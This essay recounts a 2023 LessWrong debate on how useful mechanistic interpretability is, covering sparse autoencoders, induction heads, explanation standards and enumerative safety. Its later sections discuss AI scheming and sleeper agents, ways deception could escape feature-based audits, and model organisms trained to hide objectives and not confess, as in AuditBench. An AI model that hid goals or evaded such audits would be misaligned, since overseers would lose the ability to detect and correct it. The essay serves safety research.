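# The 2023 LessWrong Dialogue on How Useful Mechanistic Interpretability Is

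## The participants, the field in late 2023 and the opening positions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Engineers choose the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the methods the network ends up using, and for the most part they do not know what those methods are. Some researchers hope that recovering them would let people check whether an advanced AI system is safe, and in particular whether it is only pretending to be. On 1 December 2023 LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, published a written debate about that hope under the title *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*

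Four people share the byline. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, the sceptics, worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and had turned against mechanistic interpretability after working on it. They recalled how this happened in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026. Around December 2022, Redwood was running a bootcamp on the subject. Shlegeris spent a week's break in the empty classroom considering whether the work deserved so much of their effort, and became much more pessimistic. Greenblatt remembered feeling that the published papers had implied a firmer understanding than the results supported. They had also listed problems that might require looking inside a model, and found that the sensible first project seldom involved producing a human-readable explanation.

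Neel Nanda took the other side. He had worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with Chris Olah, whose "Circuits" papers started much of the field. He had since joined DeepMind. Shortly before that move, he said on the podcast AXRP that mechanistic interpretability was like recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. He was also supervising junior researchers through MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, and he came to the debate looking for projects to give them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, moderated.

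### Inside a language model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, each of which computes a single number from its inputs. A model's activations are the numbers its components produce on a particular text.

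Researchers can read every activation in a model and can also change them. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with something uninformative, such as its average over many texts, and measure how much worse the model predicts. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the unaltered model's activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a statement is true.

Studying neurons one at a time mostly fails to explain such a system, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A feature here is a property of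 the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. Features can share neurons because any one text involves only a few features, so two that overlap are rarely active together.

If that is right, the features might be recoverable, and this was the field's news in the autumn of 2023. Bricken and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

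$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one point in a text, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the $f_i$. The second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so only a handful of features account for any given $x$.

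The Anthropic team applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training dictionaries on 8 billion samples of its activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. They argued that the typical entry was interpretable, unlike the typical neuron. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) had independently pursued the same idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

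Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They gave up because training on text prediction favours ambiguous neurons even where nothing forces neurons to share. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four features that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, it doesn't distinguish between them, but the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The team therefore turned to taking models apart after training. They also admitted in the paper that they had looked for a number to measure whether the autoencoder was working, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, and had found nothing satisfactory. The lack of such a measure matters for the debate two months later.

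### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already challenged expectations for interpretability in August 2023 with *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which began as a reply to Nanda's list of twenty ways the research might reduce risk. His central claim was that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. He argued that researchers had used it to explain phenomena after the fact but had not predicted any. He also considered detecting deception out of reach, because only the top two of researcher Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability offered any defence against a deceptive model, and the field was at the second-lowest level. If DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a model deceiving, Segerie expected that it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

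Greenblatt cited the post in the dialogue as relevant prior work and said it had dissuaded him from writing something similar. He agreed with its pessimism about mechanistic interpretability, but thought it wrongly extended that pessimism to less ambitious ways of understanding a model's internals, which he considered promising. He also thought it should have made clear that a very speculative bet can deserve some resources even without a worked-out path to impact.

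The first complaint depends on a definition of mechanistic interpretability that Greenblatt supplied and Nanda accepted. Under this definition, researchers work from the bottom up, matching low-level components, such as neurons or circuits (small groups of connected components), to the parts of an algorithm a human can understand, and then building towards an understanding of the whole. A probe does not qualify, since it can show that a model represents some property without explaining how the model computes it. The term has since come to be used more loosely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include the study of internal computations at any level of detail, so long as it bears on how the model produces its behaviour. The sceptics' case is against mechanistic interpretability in the narrower sense, which excludes much of the work now called by that name.

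Reviewing his post around the start of 2025, Segerie wrote that he had been too confident about the limits of the method and that sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well. He now considered "out of reach" a little too strong for detecting deception with interpretability, though he thought auditing for it without interpretability was still much simpler. He withdrew most of his argument that publishing such research was dangerous, and conceded that he had undervalued understanding for its own sake. He kept his central claim, but with less certainty about the future. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

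### Where the two sides began

Greenblatt opened the dialogue by calling himself "somewhat skeptical". He thought the existing work was not useful and seemed very far from becoming so. In his view, it explained little of what makes models perform well, even after the dictionary-learning results, which had raised his opinion of the field. He also knew of no convincing account of how the research would solve the hard problems, such as auditing a model for deception or supervising a superhuman model whose actions people cannot follow. He still thought it reasonable to put some resources into the field, since it is hard to be confident that a new field will fail.

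He had described his standard for success more fully in a comment under Segerie's post. Researchers would have to be able to pick any part of a model at random and almost always understand it very well. He thought human concepts would compress the explanation, but perhaps only a thousandfold. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the explanation would then be at least 100 million words long, or about 200,000 pages. He saw no easier way for bottom-up work to determine whether a model is deceiving its makers and still compete with simpler methods.

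Nanda agreed with much of this, including that the research was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability itself, though he objected to "very far" because nobody can forecast a young field with much confidence. His disagreement rested on two intuitions. The first was that a partial explanation can be worth having, since the gist of a mechanism, or its most important part, may be enough. The second was that models have real structure. Networks could have turned out to be an incomprehensible mess inside, but researchers had found components with recognisable functions, among them "induction heads", which continue repeated patterns, and a neuron that fires on French text. He added that models also look very messy in many ways, and that he did not know how to reconcile the two observations.

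So the participants agreed on whether the field had produced anything useful by December 2023, but disagreed about how to interpret its partial successes. Nanda took them as signs that full explanations might exist. The sceptics thought they fell short of a standard that Greenblatt, later in the dialogue, put at around 99 percent of a model's performance.

The sceptics told Nanda that, on their view, his students should either try to do something immediately useful with a model's internals or test whether the ambitious hopes could be met at all, rather than extend mediocre explanations to larger models. Greenblatt was willing to support the field for a while, as a government might protect an infant industry, provided that someone eventually compared its methods with the alternatives. Nanda was already keen on projects that start from a practical question, such as why models refuse some requests.

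### Whether research needs a theory of change

Nanda suspected an underlying difference about method. He asked whether a research programme needs a careful theory of change, which is an account of how the work leads to the desired result, and whether researchers need to backchain, or reason from that result to what they should do today. The alternative he raised was that it might be enough for the work to look promising, provided researchers will get some feedback from reality along the way.

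The sceptics wanted a research programme to have either empirical grounding or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful. A programme could most easily be empirically grounded by being useful for some task and getting better at it over time. Programmes with neither worried them. They were content for many individual researchers never to think about usefulness, so long as some people in the field did.

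Nanda had explained on AXRP why he favored a looser rule. Much of the field was still learning the basic principles of how networks work, and he thought it could be a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic science, because its results tend to prove useful in ways nobody planned. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had made the point more sharply in reply to Segerie, arguing that no one could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. Ngo thought that people working on AI safety reason backwards too much from the end they want, and spend too little time looking for lines of inquiry that give useful feedback.

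That is a good argument against demanding a list of applications in advance. It is weaker against the sceptics, who had asked for feedback and disagreed mainly about what should count as feedback. An explanation that looks right to the person who found it is weak evidence, and Anthropic's failure to find a satisfactory measure for its autoencoders suggests that researchers had little other evidence. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had already described a middle position in the comments on Segerie's post. He favoured applying interpretability to practical tasks, even where other methods might do better, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task. He did not try to plan backwards from an eventual use.

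Nanda later came to a similar view, very close to the first of the sceptics' two conditions. He now runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) he described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where progress on a measurable stand-in task can show whether a method works.

The participants also left a related disagreement unresolved. The sceptics thought people could come to trust many techniques that use a model's internals by seeing them work in varied circumstances, without an explanation of the mechanism. Nanda expected such techniques to exist but had no confidence in any particular one, and would want to check it with mechanistic interpretability.

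### How it ended

Both sides had said at the outset that they hoped to find a crux, a specific point on which a change of mind would change the larger conclusion, but they ran out of time before finding one. In a closing remark, the sceptics' side regretted that the dialogue had reached neither consensus nor a crux on several important claims, and suggested a second conversation on a single topic. Nanda agreed it was a shame that they had reached no real conclusions, though he had found the argument for the 99 percent figure interesting.

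Some readers got more from the dialogue than the participants did. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, welcomed a clearer statement of the Redwood view, but guessed that most people in the field do not think their work depends on explaining nearly all of a model's performance. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the field was looking for the wrong thing and should look for small sets of variables that almost completely determine some other part of the computation. Each such finding would be progress, he said, because it would rule out the influence of everything else, and none would require a full explanation first. Shah replied that the field was already doing this, and that the hard part was getting anywhere near the required precision with a small set.

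LessWrong also curated the dialogue, meaning that the site recommended it to readers, though with some hesitation. The curator, apparently the LessWrong user kave, wrote that progress in mechanistic interpretability would be a very big deal if it were real, which made thoughtful arguments to the contrary worth reading. The curator also complained that the best material was scattered through the conversation and never became deep or concrete enough for a reader to think the claims through. One takeaway for the curator was that much of what matters for safety presumably lies in the difference between weaker and stronger models, so an explanation has to account for that difference. Another was that it was an open question whether induction heads, the field's best-known discovery, exist in the sense people had supposed.

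## Induction heads, the French neuron and the 99 percent standard

Nanda offered induction heads and the French neuron as evidence that language models contain structure people can understand. The sceptics agreed that models have more structure than a random network, but they did not think anyone had explained either example. Their objection led to an argument about how much of a component's behaviour an explanation has to capture to count as adequate.

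### Induction heads

An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If token A was immediately followed by token B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. For example, after one mention of Ada Lovelace, a second "Ada" raises the probability of "Lovelace". This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then finds a position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position into the prediction.

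The idea comes from two Anthropic papers that Nanda had worked on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) decoded this algorithm from the parameters of small models. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda cautioned that multiplying out the matrices had produced one term that performed induction, which did not show that the head did nothing else. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters that continued repeated sequences of random tokens, a task where knowledge of language doesn't help. It also linked these heads causally to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

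Shlegeris replied that our world has no induction heads, if the term means heads "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". He guessed that the hypothesis might cover less than 1 percent of what was going on. Nanda thought this "crazy low" and asked whether he meant a specific test: replace the head with computer code that does strict induction, and see how much of the model's performance comes back. The usual score for such a test is the loss recovered,

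$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss after researchers ablate the component, and $L_{\text{explained}}$ is its loss when the proposed explanation stands in for the component. An explanation no better than the ablation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100 percent.

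Shlegeris had not meant that. He thought strict induction might recover 10 to 20 percent of the loss on Nanda's test. Greenblatt thought this was about right, based on Redwood's results with causal scrubbing. In that method, researchers replace a component's activations with ones it produces on other texts, choosing only replacements that should make no difference if their explanation is correct. If the loss rises, the explanation has left out something that matters.

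The two figures measure different things. Experiments support the 10 to 20 percent figure, but Shlegeris gave no formula or source for the lower one. Greenblatt doubted the lower figure for small models built only from attention heads, where he expected a much higher share, though he conceded that it might hold for big models.

Nanda did not defend strict induction as a full account. He expected many variants, such as heads that match a longer run of tokens, heads that choose between B and C when both have followed A, and heads that handle a word splitting into different tokens the second time. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes another kind of head, which attends to the subject of a relationship and raises the probability of its object, so it retrieves a related word rather than just the next one in a repeated sequence.

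So "induction" is a reasonable name for a family of behaviours, but it doesn't reliably predict what any one head will output. Nanda reached a similar conclusion. He still counted induction heads as evidence of structure, but conceded that they might also be evidence against the hope that models are very clean.

### The French neuron and the residual

The neuron that fires on French text is a simpler example of the same problem. Shlegeris suggested it might be doing something inexplicable that happens to occur only in French. Greenblatt added that a model may have many neurons that look roughly like this one, and they can't all be doing the same job. Each is probably doing something more specific.

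Greenblatt worried about the residual, the part of a component's behaviour that the explanation leaves out. For a neuron, this is the difference between its true value on each input and the value the explanation predicts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the explanation predicts 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, while the real neuron varies between 0.5 and 1.5 depending on the grammar of the sentence. The label "French neuron" would be correct, but the rest of the model might rely on that variation. Greenblatt saw support for this in Anthropic's finding that a feature in a small dictionary tends to split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary.

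Nanda agreed with all of it. His team had studied the neuron only on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, rather than on the broad mixture of text that a model learns from. They had not tried very hard to show that it responded only to French. They had also found several French neurons, some much more important than others. He had meant the example only to show more structure than chance would produce. Greenblatt accepted that, and said he worried that the field needed much higher standards.

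### Copy suppression

Nanda's best example of a component explained across the full range of a model's text was an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study he supervised, argues that the head's main role is to stop the model from repeating itself. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word is already there. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

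To test this, the team took the 5 percent of predictions on which the head had the most effect and sampled from those where ablating it made the model worse. About 80 percent of the sample fitted the description. They also examined the head's parameters directly. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7 percent, when the model is predicting a token, the head's strongest match is that same token.

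For their main result, the team deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own score. They then compared how far this moved the model's predicted probabilities from their original values with how far ablating the head's entire direct effect moved them. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9 percent of the effect, which Nanda cited as 77 percent.

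This is not loss recovered, although Nanda described it that way. McDougall and colleagues used a statistic called KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, and they reported loss separately. They also ran a harsher test, in which they recomputed where the head attends using only the part of its input that their theory said should matter. The results depend heavily on the choice of test:

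| Test of the copy suppression explanation | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|
| Keep only copy suppression, measured by KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Same test, measured by net change in loss | 82% |
| Same test, measured by absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Recompute attention from the predicted token alone (KL divergence) | 25% |
| Same, adding related words and factors fitted to each token | 61% |

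The net figure is more favorable than the absolute one because it lets gains and losses on different tokens cancel, and the head harms almost as many predictions as it helps. Nanda gave 30 to 40 percent for the stricter test, which lies between the 25 and 61 percent in the paper. The low scores on that test reflect a gap in the theory, since the team said they could not explain precisely when or how much the suppression happens. The 77 percent test does not require anyone to know how strongly the head will act, because it leaves the head's own attention strengths in place for the tokens it keeps.

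Shlegeris objected that an explanation that recovers 30 to 40 percent is not complete, and that the standard should be closer to "many nines of reliability" than to merely more than half. He also asked Nanda why 50 percent on one component should count as a promising sign for the field.

The percentage is weak evidence by itself. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to other heads in the last layers of GPT-2 Small, many scored above 50 percent, though none scored as high as the copy suppression head. A score of 50 percent therefore does not show that an explanation is correct. The results from the parameters are more persuasive because they predict the head's behaviour on nearly any token. The idea has also proved useful elsewhere. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) examined heads that seemed to favour true statements over false ones in the prompt,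 and concluded that these heads were suppressing copies in general, since strengthening them could also inhibit correct facts. The work thus gave some support to the view that some heads have a main job that people can describe, but little reason to think that a nearly complete description was close.

### Why 99 percent?

Greenblatt's argument for a much higher standard starts from how little separates a good model from a very good one when the comparison is with a broken model. Take some illustrative numbers. Suppose a strong model has a loss of 1.8, an older and weaker model has a loss of 1.9, and ablation raises the strong model's loss to 7.0. If the weaker model stood in as the "explanation" of the stronger one, it would score

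$$\frac{7.0 - 1.9}{7.0 - 1.8} = \frac{5.1}{5.2} \approx 98\%$$

An explanation that recovers 90 percent has a loss of about 2.3, far worse than the weaker model's. It might cover only grammar and common phrases, and miss everything the stronger model can do that the weaker one can't. Even at 99 percent the loss is about 1.85, only halfway from the weaker model's loss to the stronger model's.

Greenblatt estimated that an explanation that recovered less than about 98 percent would degrade OpenAI's GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. He used predictions based on the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens as the ablated baseline. He called this "napkin math" and said he should check the numbers.

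He worried that a 90 percent explanation would cover only abilities that had never posed a safety problem. It might include some of what was new in GPT-4, but no one could tell that from the score. He thought this mattered most for ambitious uses of the research, such as auditing a model for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals.

Nanda asked whether it would help to measure how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the number. In the example above, an explanation with a loss of 1.85 scores 99 percent against the ablated model and 50 percent against the weaker model, and one still has to decide which score is good enough.

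Greenblatt preferred to convert the loss into training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Models improve fairly predictably with more compute, with diminishing returns, so one can estimate how much compute a model would need to do as well as the explanation. If the weaker model in the example had used a tenth of the stronger one's compute, an explanation that recovered 98 percent of the loss would account for 10 percent of the compute. The conversion gives proper weight to the last few points of loss, which take the most training compute and include whatever is new in the latest model.

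Greenblatt derived the threshold by imagining an explanation of a whole model, but explained in the comments that the 99 percent referred to the loss explained for a component. Small errors in individual heads like those discussed above can add up when explanations replace hundreds of them, so 99 percent for each component does not guarantee 99 percent for the whole model.

### Replies to the argument

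Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but was not convinced that the field needed 99 percent. He thought most of the difference that mattered for safety lay in a few crucial places where GPT-4 got the answer right and GPT-3.5 did not, and he doubted that GPT-4 was slightly better everywhere. As he recalled, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* found that larger models differed mainly in predicting more tokens almost perfectly. The models in that study, however, were far smaller than GPT-3.5.

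If Nanda is right about this, an explanation could score 90 percent on average over all text and include the crucial predictions, or score 99 percent and miss them. That is a reason to measure performance on those predictions, but it does not show that a low average score is safe. Nanda expected any attempt to certify a model by listing its features to need a standard of about 99.9 percent.

Elsewhere in the dialogue, the participants discussed measuring an explanation by how much of a model's performance it recovers. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-4 solves 50 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, and that GPT-3.5 solves 20 percent. He said he would be impressed by an explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40 percent, which would have captured something the weaker model lacked. Shlegeris suggested a similar project to Nanda's students, in which they would add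 an explanation taken from a large model to a small one and try to bring the small model 80 percent of the way to the large model's performance.

This seems the best of the replies, because it keeps the sceptics' demand but replaces an arbitrary threshold with a result that anyone can recognise. It does not make the work easier, however, because a great many mechanisms contribute to the result, and Greenblatt expected 40 percent on APPS to be hard for much the same reason as 98 percent on ordinary text. Conmy, one of the lead researchers on copy suppression, argued in the comments that performance on all text does not matter if researchers judge explanations on narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed, but warned that keeping 80 percent of a model's success on a task is much harder than recovering 80 percent of its loss.

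Shlegeris added that finding the few heads responsible for an answer would not be enough, since someone would still have to say what those heads do. Nanda accepted this.

#### Does ablation give a fair score?

Nanda also questioned the measurement, because any ablation puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing a head's output with its average can upset the scale of the activations that later layers receive, and replacing it with output from another text can introduce information that doesn't belong. One head may also exist partly to cancel another. Some of the missing performance might therefore come from flaws in the experiments rather than in the explanation. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since the explanation might be wrong in an important way.

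The copy suppression work found this problem in GPT-2 Small. The team gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for instance, John and Mary visit a shop and Mary hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". When they ablated three heads that supply the name, later heads changed their behaviour and made up part of the difference. Two copy suppression heads accounted for 39 percent of this repair, because they suppressed less when there was less of a prediction to suppress. An ablation score therefore includes the effect of changes in the rest of the network, which can make a component look less important than it is.

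The opposite error is also possible. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which an edit to a model's activations changed its answer through a route the model had not been using. The edit therefore did not identify the mechanism that normally produces the answer.

Nanda was right to distrust the exact percentages, but that is no reason to assume the true figure is higher. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a simple correction on top of it. This might remove some of the disturbance, but the retrained parts might then supply what the explanation lacked.

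#### Can researchers keep working on the residual?

John Wentworth, whose proposal to look for small sets of controlling variables drew a reply from Rohin Shah, thought 99 percent was a reasonable everyday standard, but that the field lacked persistence. In his view, researchers who recover less should study the residual, explain part of it, and repeat until they reach 99 percent, as other sciences do.

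Shah answered that people had tried to meet the 99 percent standard, but that existing methods lose the sparsity that makes an explanation useful. A circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover that much of the loss. He guessed that this happens because the networks really are messy, and that it will persist with better methods. Wentworth blamed primitive tools and expected better ones to fix the problem.

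Experience with current methods supported Shah's view, but it cannot show whether the problem lies in the methods or in the models. If it lies in the models, a 99 percent explanation might still exist at the enormous length Greenblatt had once estimated, but nobody could use it as a summary. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability because he was not convinced that useful applications require a 99 percent explanation.

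### Progress since 2023

OpenAI soon produced a measurement of the kind Greenblatt wanted. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

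The result was a technical advance on Anthropic's decomposition of a one-layer model a year earlier, but the 10 percent overstates how much anyone understood. The autoencoder can reproduce the activations without anyone knowing what its features mean. If researchers used an English description of each feature to predict its activity, the score would presumably fall. In the dialogue, Greenblatt had said he would be very impressed by explanations of arbitrary components of GPT-2 Medium if explanations that good, extended to every component, would match the performance of GPT-2 Small. A reconstruction of GPT-4's activations does not meet that test, even though GPT-4 is a much larger model.

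Shlegeris saw little change on the narrower question of how well people could explain a given part of a model. In a May 2025 comment on Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he estimated that explanations covered 20 to 50 percent, even for small parts. The explanation of the copy suppression head had already scored in or above that range in 2023, depending on the test.

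Better autoencoders have not settled the matter, partly because a more accurate reconstruction is not necessarily a better explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite BatchTopK, which reconstructs activations more accurately than its predecessor but has mixed results against a rival method on how much it damages the model's predictions. They also report a test on artificial data built from 128 known features. One standard autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. Researchers could not detect such a failure directly in a real language model, because they have no list of its true features to check against.

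Opinions differ on how fast the field is progressing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him it was on the right track and had a real chance of success, though he added that AI as a whole was further ahead and moving very quickly. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still described understanding as lagging behind capabilities, and warned that the gap could widen as models grow. Nanda took a middle view. In July 2025, some months before he announced his team's change of direction, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he had come to see mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many, with a high chance of mattering a moderate amount.

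## Enumerative safety: listing a model's features to rule out deception

High standards of explanation matter most for enumerative safety, a plan to list all of a model's features to show that none is dangerous. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic sketched the idea in 2022, and Olah returned to it twice the following year. In a February talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), he said that people working on safety most want to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. His best guess was that they could support such a claim by showing that no feature takes part in the model deliberately doing it.

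Ordinary testing can't rule out deception, because testers see only the situations they try, and a scheming model would probably behave well in those. Olah noted in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that machine learning normally deals with average performance over a known distribution, whereas ruling out deception requires a claim about the worst case, including situations unlike any in training. A model has a finite number of features, so a complete list would in some sense cover everything it could do, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. Olah called this a "north star" for his team, but also a vague and highly speculative idea with a significant chance of not working.

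The 2022 version of the plan aimed at claims such as "no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in these circuits", which require a map of the connections between features as well as a list of them. Finding a feature for deception proves little, because a model has to represent lying to follow a crime novel. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), which describes how the approach got its name, adds that a feature with unknown behaviour could also count against a model's safety.

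If each neuron represented one feature, researchers could list a model's features by listing its neurons. Superposition prevents this, and Olah worried about it more than about the size of the models, because a rarely active feature could lie in a direction nobody had examined. Language has many such features. Olah guessed that his name appears once in 100 million or a billion tokens, yet many language models can identify him.

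Sparse autoencoders made the plan seem closer to feasible. In 2024 Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the paper version of that work, reports features that concern safety-relevant topics and change the model's outputs in the expected ways. It says these features are plausibly useful for safety, but that the work does not show that any of them are.

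### How much evidence could a list provide?

Nobody defended enumerative safety in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Nanda was fairly pessimistic about it, given his 99.9 percent standard. Rohin Shah wrote in the comments that he doubted it for much the same reasons as the sceptics.

Shlegeris thought the evidence for safety would grow with the proportion of features explained, and that there was probably no single threshold at which it became good enough. He proposed measuring this evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a clean result is if the model is safe than if it is scheming.

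A toy calculation shows how this might work. Suppose that safe models always pass the audit, that the scheming sits in one random part of the model, that researchers examine a share $c$ of the parts, and that they recognise scheming with probability $r$ when they look at it. Then

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{1 - c\,r}$$

If researchers always recognise scheming when they examine it, 90 percent coverage gives a ratio of 10, 99 percent gives 100, and 99.9 percent gives 1,000. If they recognise it only nine times in ten, the ratio can't exceed 10, even when they have examined everything.

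Greenblatt argued that the plan could miss scheming whether the explanation of the model was partial or complete. If an explanation leaves out most of a model's components, the scheming could be in those components. Even if researchers translated the whole model into a huge program, in which every variable had a meaning people could understand and changing it had roughly the expected effect, each line might look harmless while many lines together amounted to scheming. Similarly, people can understand every rule of a large organisation without foreseeing what it will do. A very clean internal structure might rule this out, but he thought a model was very unlikely to have one.

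He therefore doubted that mechanistic interpretability, even if it went well, would ever lower the odds he gave to scheming by more than a factor of ten. A 20 percent probability of scheming is odds of 1 to 4. A tenfold update makes them 1 to 40, or about 2.4 percent. That is a large reduction from one kind of evidence, but getting from 20 percent to one in a thousand would take a factor of about 250.

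Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the coverage problem more concrete in his later review of his 2023 critique. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. He expected that an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would reveal no deception feature, because the relevant activations never occur in that data. Autoencoders learn from a sample of a model's behaviour, so a feature list made with them has some of the same weakness as testing, which it was supposed to overcome. He also suspected that some features are spread over several layers and that others are beyond human understanding, since language models already predict text better than people do.

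#### Finding deception is easier than excluding it

Greenblatt thought that interpretability could much more easily provide strong evidence that a model is deceptive than that it is not, because a single input that reveals deception is enough, while proof of safety has to cover every input. Researchers might use what they learned about the model's internals to construct an input that makes it try to take over. If the model did so when they ran it, the result would be convincing even if their theory of the internals was mostly wrong. He added that other techniques that use a model's internals would be alternatives to interpretability for this purpose.

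He also allowed that partial understanding might be enough to rule some things out. People can already rule out much problematic reasoning by reading the steps a model writes before its answer, without knowing how it produces them. A list of features might work similarly. He was sceptical, because the list might miss interesting processes, but he found the idea plausible enough to want researchers to test it soon.

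#### The argument from sampling

A commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought coverage might matter less than Greenblatt supposed, because scheming might involve a lot of the model. If at least 1 percent of its circuits differed recognisably from those of an honest model, he argued, a few hundred circuits chosen at random should normally include one. With 300 circuits, the chance of missing them all is

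$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So assuming no false alarms, a clean sample would be about twenty times more likely from an honest model than from a scheming one. This exceeds Greenblatt's limit with coverage far below 99.9 percent.

The argument works only if researchers can recognise a scheming circuit when they sample one. If scheming involves 1 percent of circuits but researchers can identify only a tenth of those, the chance of missing them all rises to 74 percent, and finding none is very weak evidence that the model is honest. Dearnaley suggested that a scheming circuit might be recognisable because it depends on an internal switch between honest-looking and power-seeking behaviour. But he also noted that a model has to learn how human liars operate in order to predict what people write. An honest model would therefore contain similar machinery, and researchers would have to tell a circuit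 that represents a liar from one that makes the model lie. Greenblatt had already said that the chance of success would depend on how researchers sampled components and how many of those components would reveal the scheming. The two men disagreed about how large that number was likely to be, and neither had a measurement of it.

### Testing on model organisms

The obvious way to test the tools is to build a deceptive model and see whether they expose it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. Shlegeris did not see how to make this a fair test. If the builders may use only simple methods, such as training on examples of the bad behaviour, the flaw may be much easier to find than one that arose naturally. If they may use any method, they can train the model to defeat the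 tools, which might then fail even though they would have caught a model that became deceptive on its own.

In a prominent test of this kind at Anthropic in 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to give answers that reward models (the systems that score answers during training) would rate highly, even where those ratings were mistaken. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders helped, because features active in the model pointed towards the objective. But the successful teams also had the training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model, so the result doesn't show how much of their success came from interpretability rather than the data.

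#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models. The investigator could always chat with its target and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

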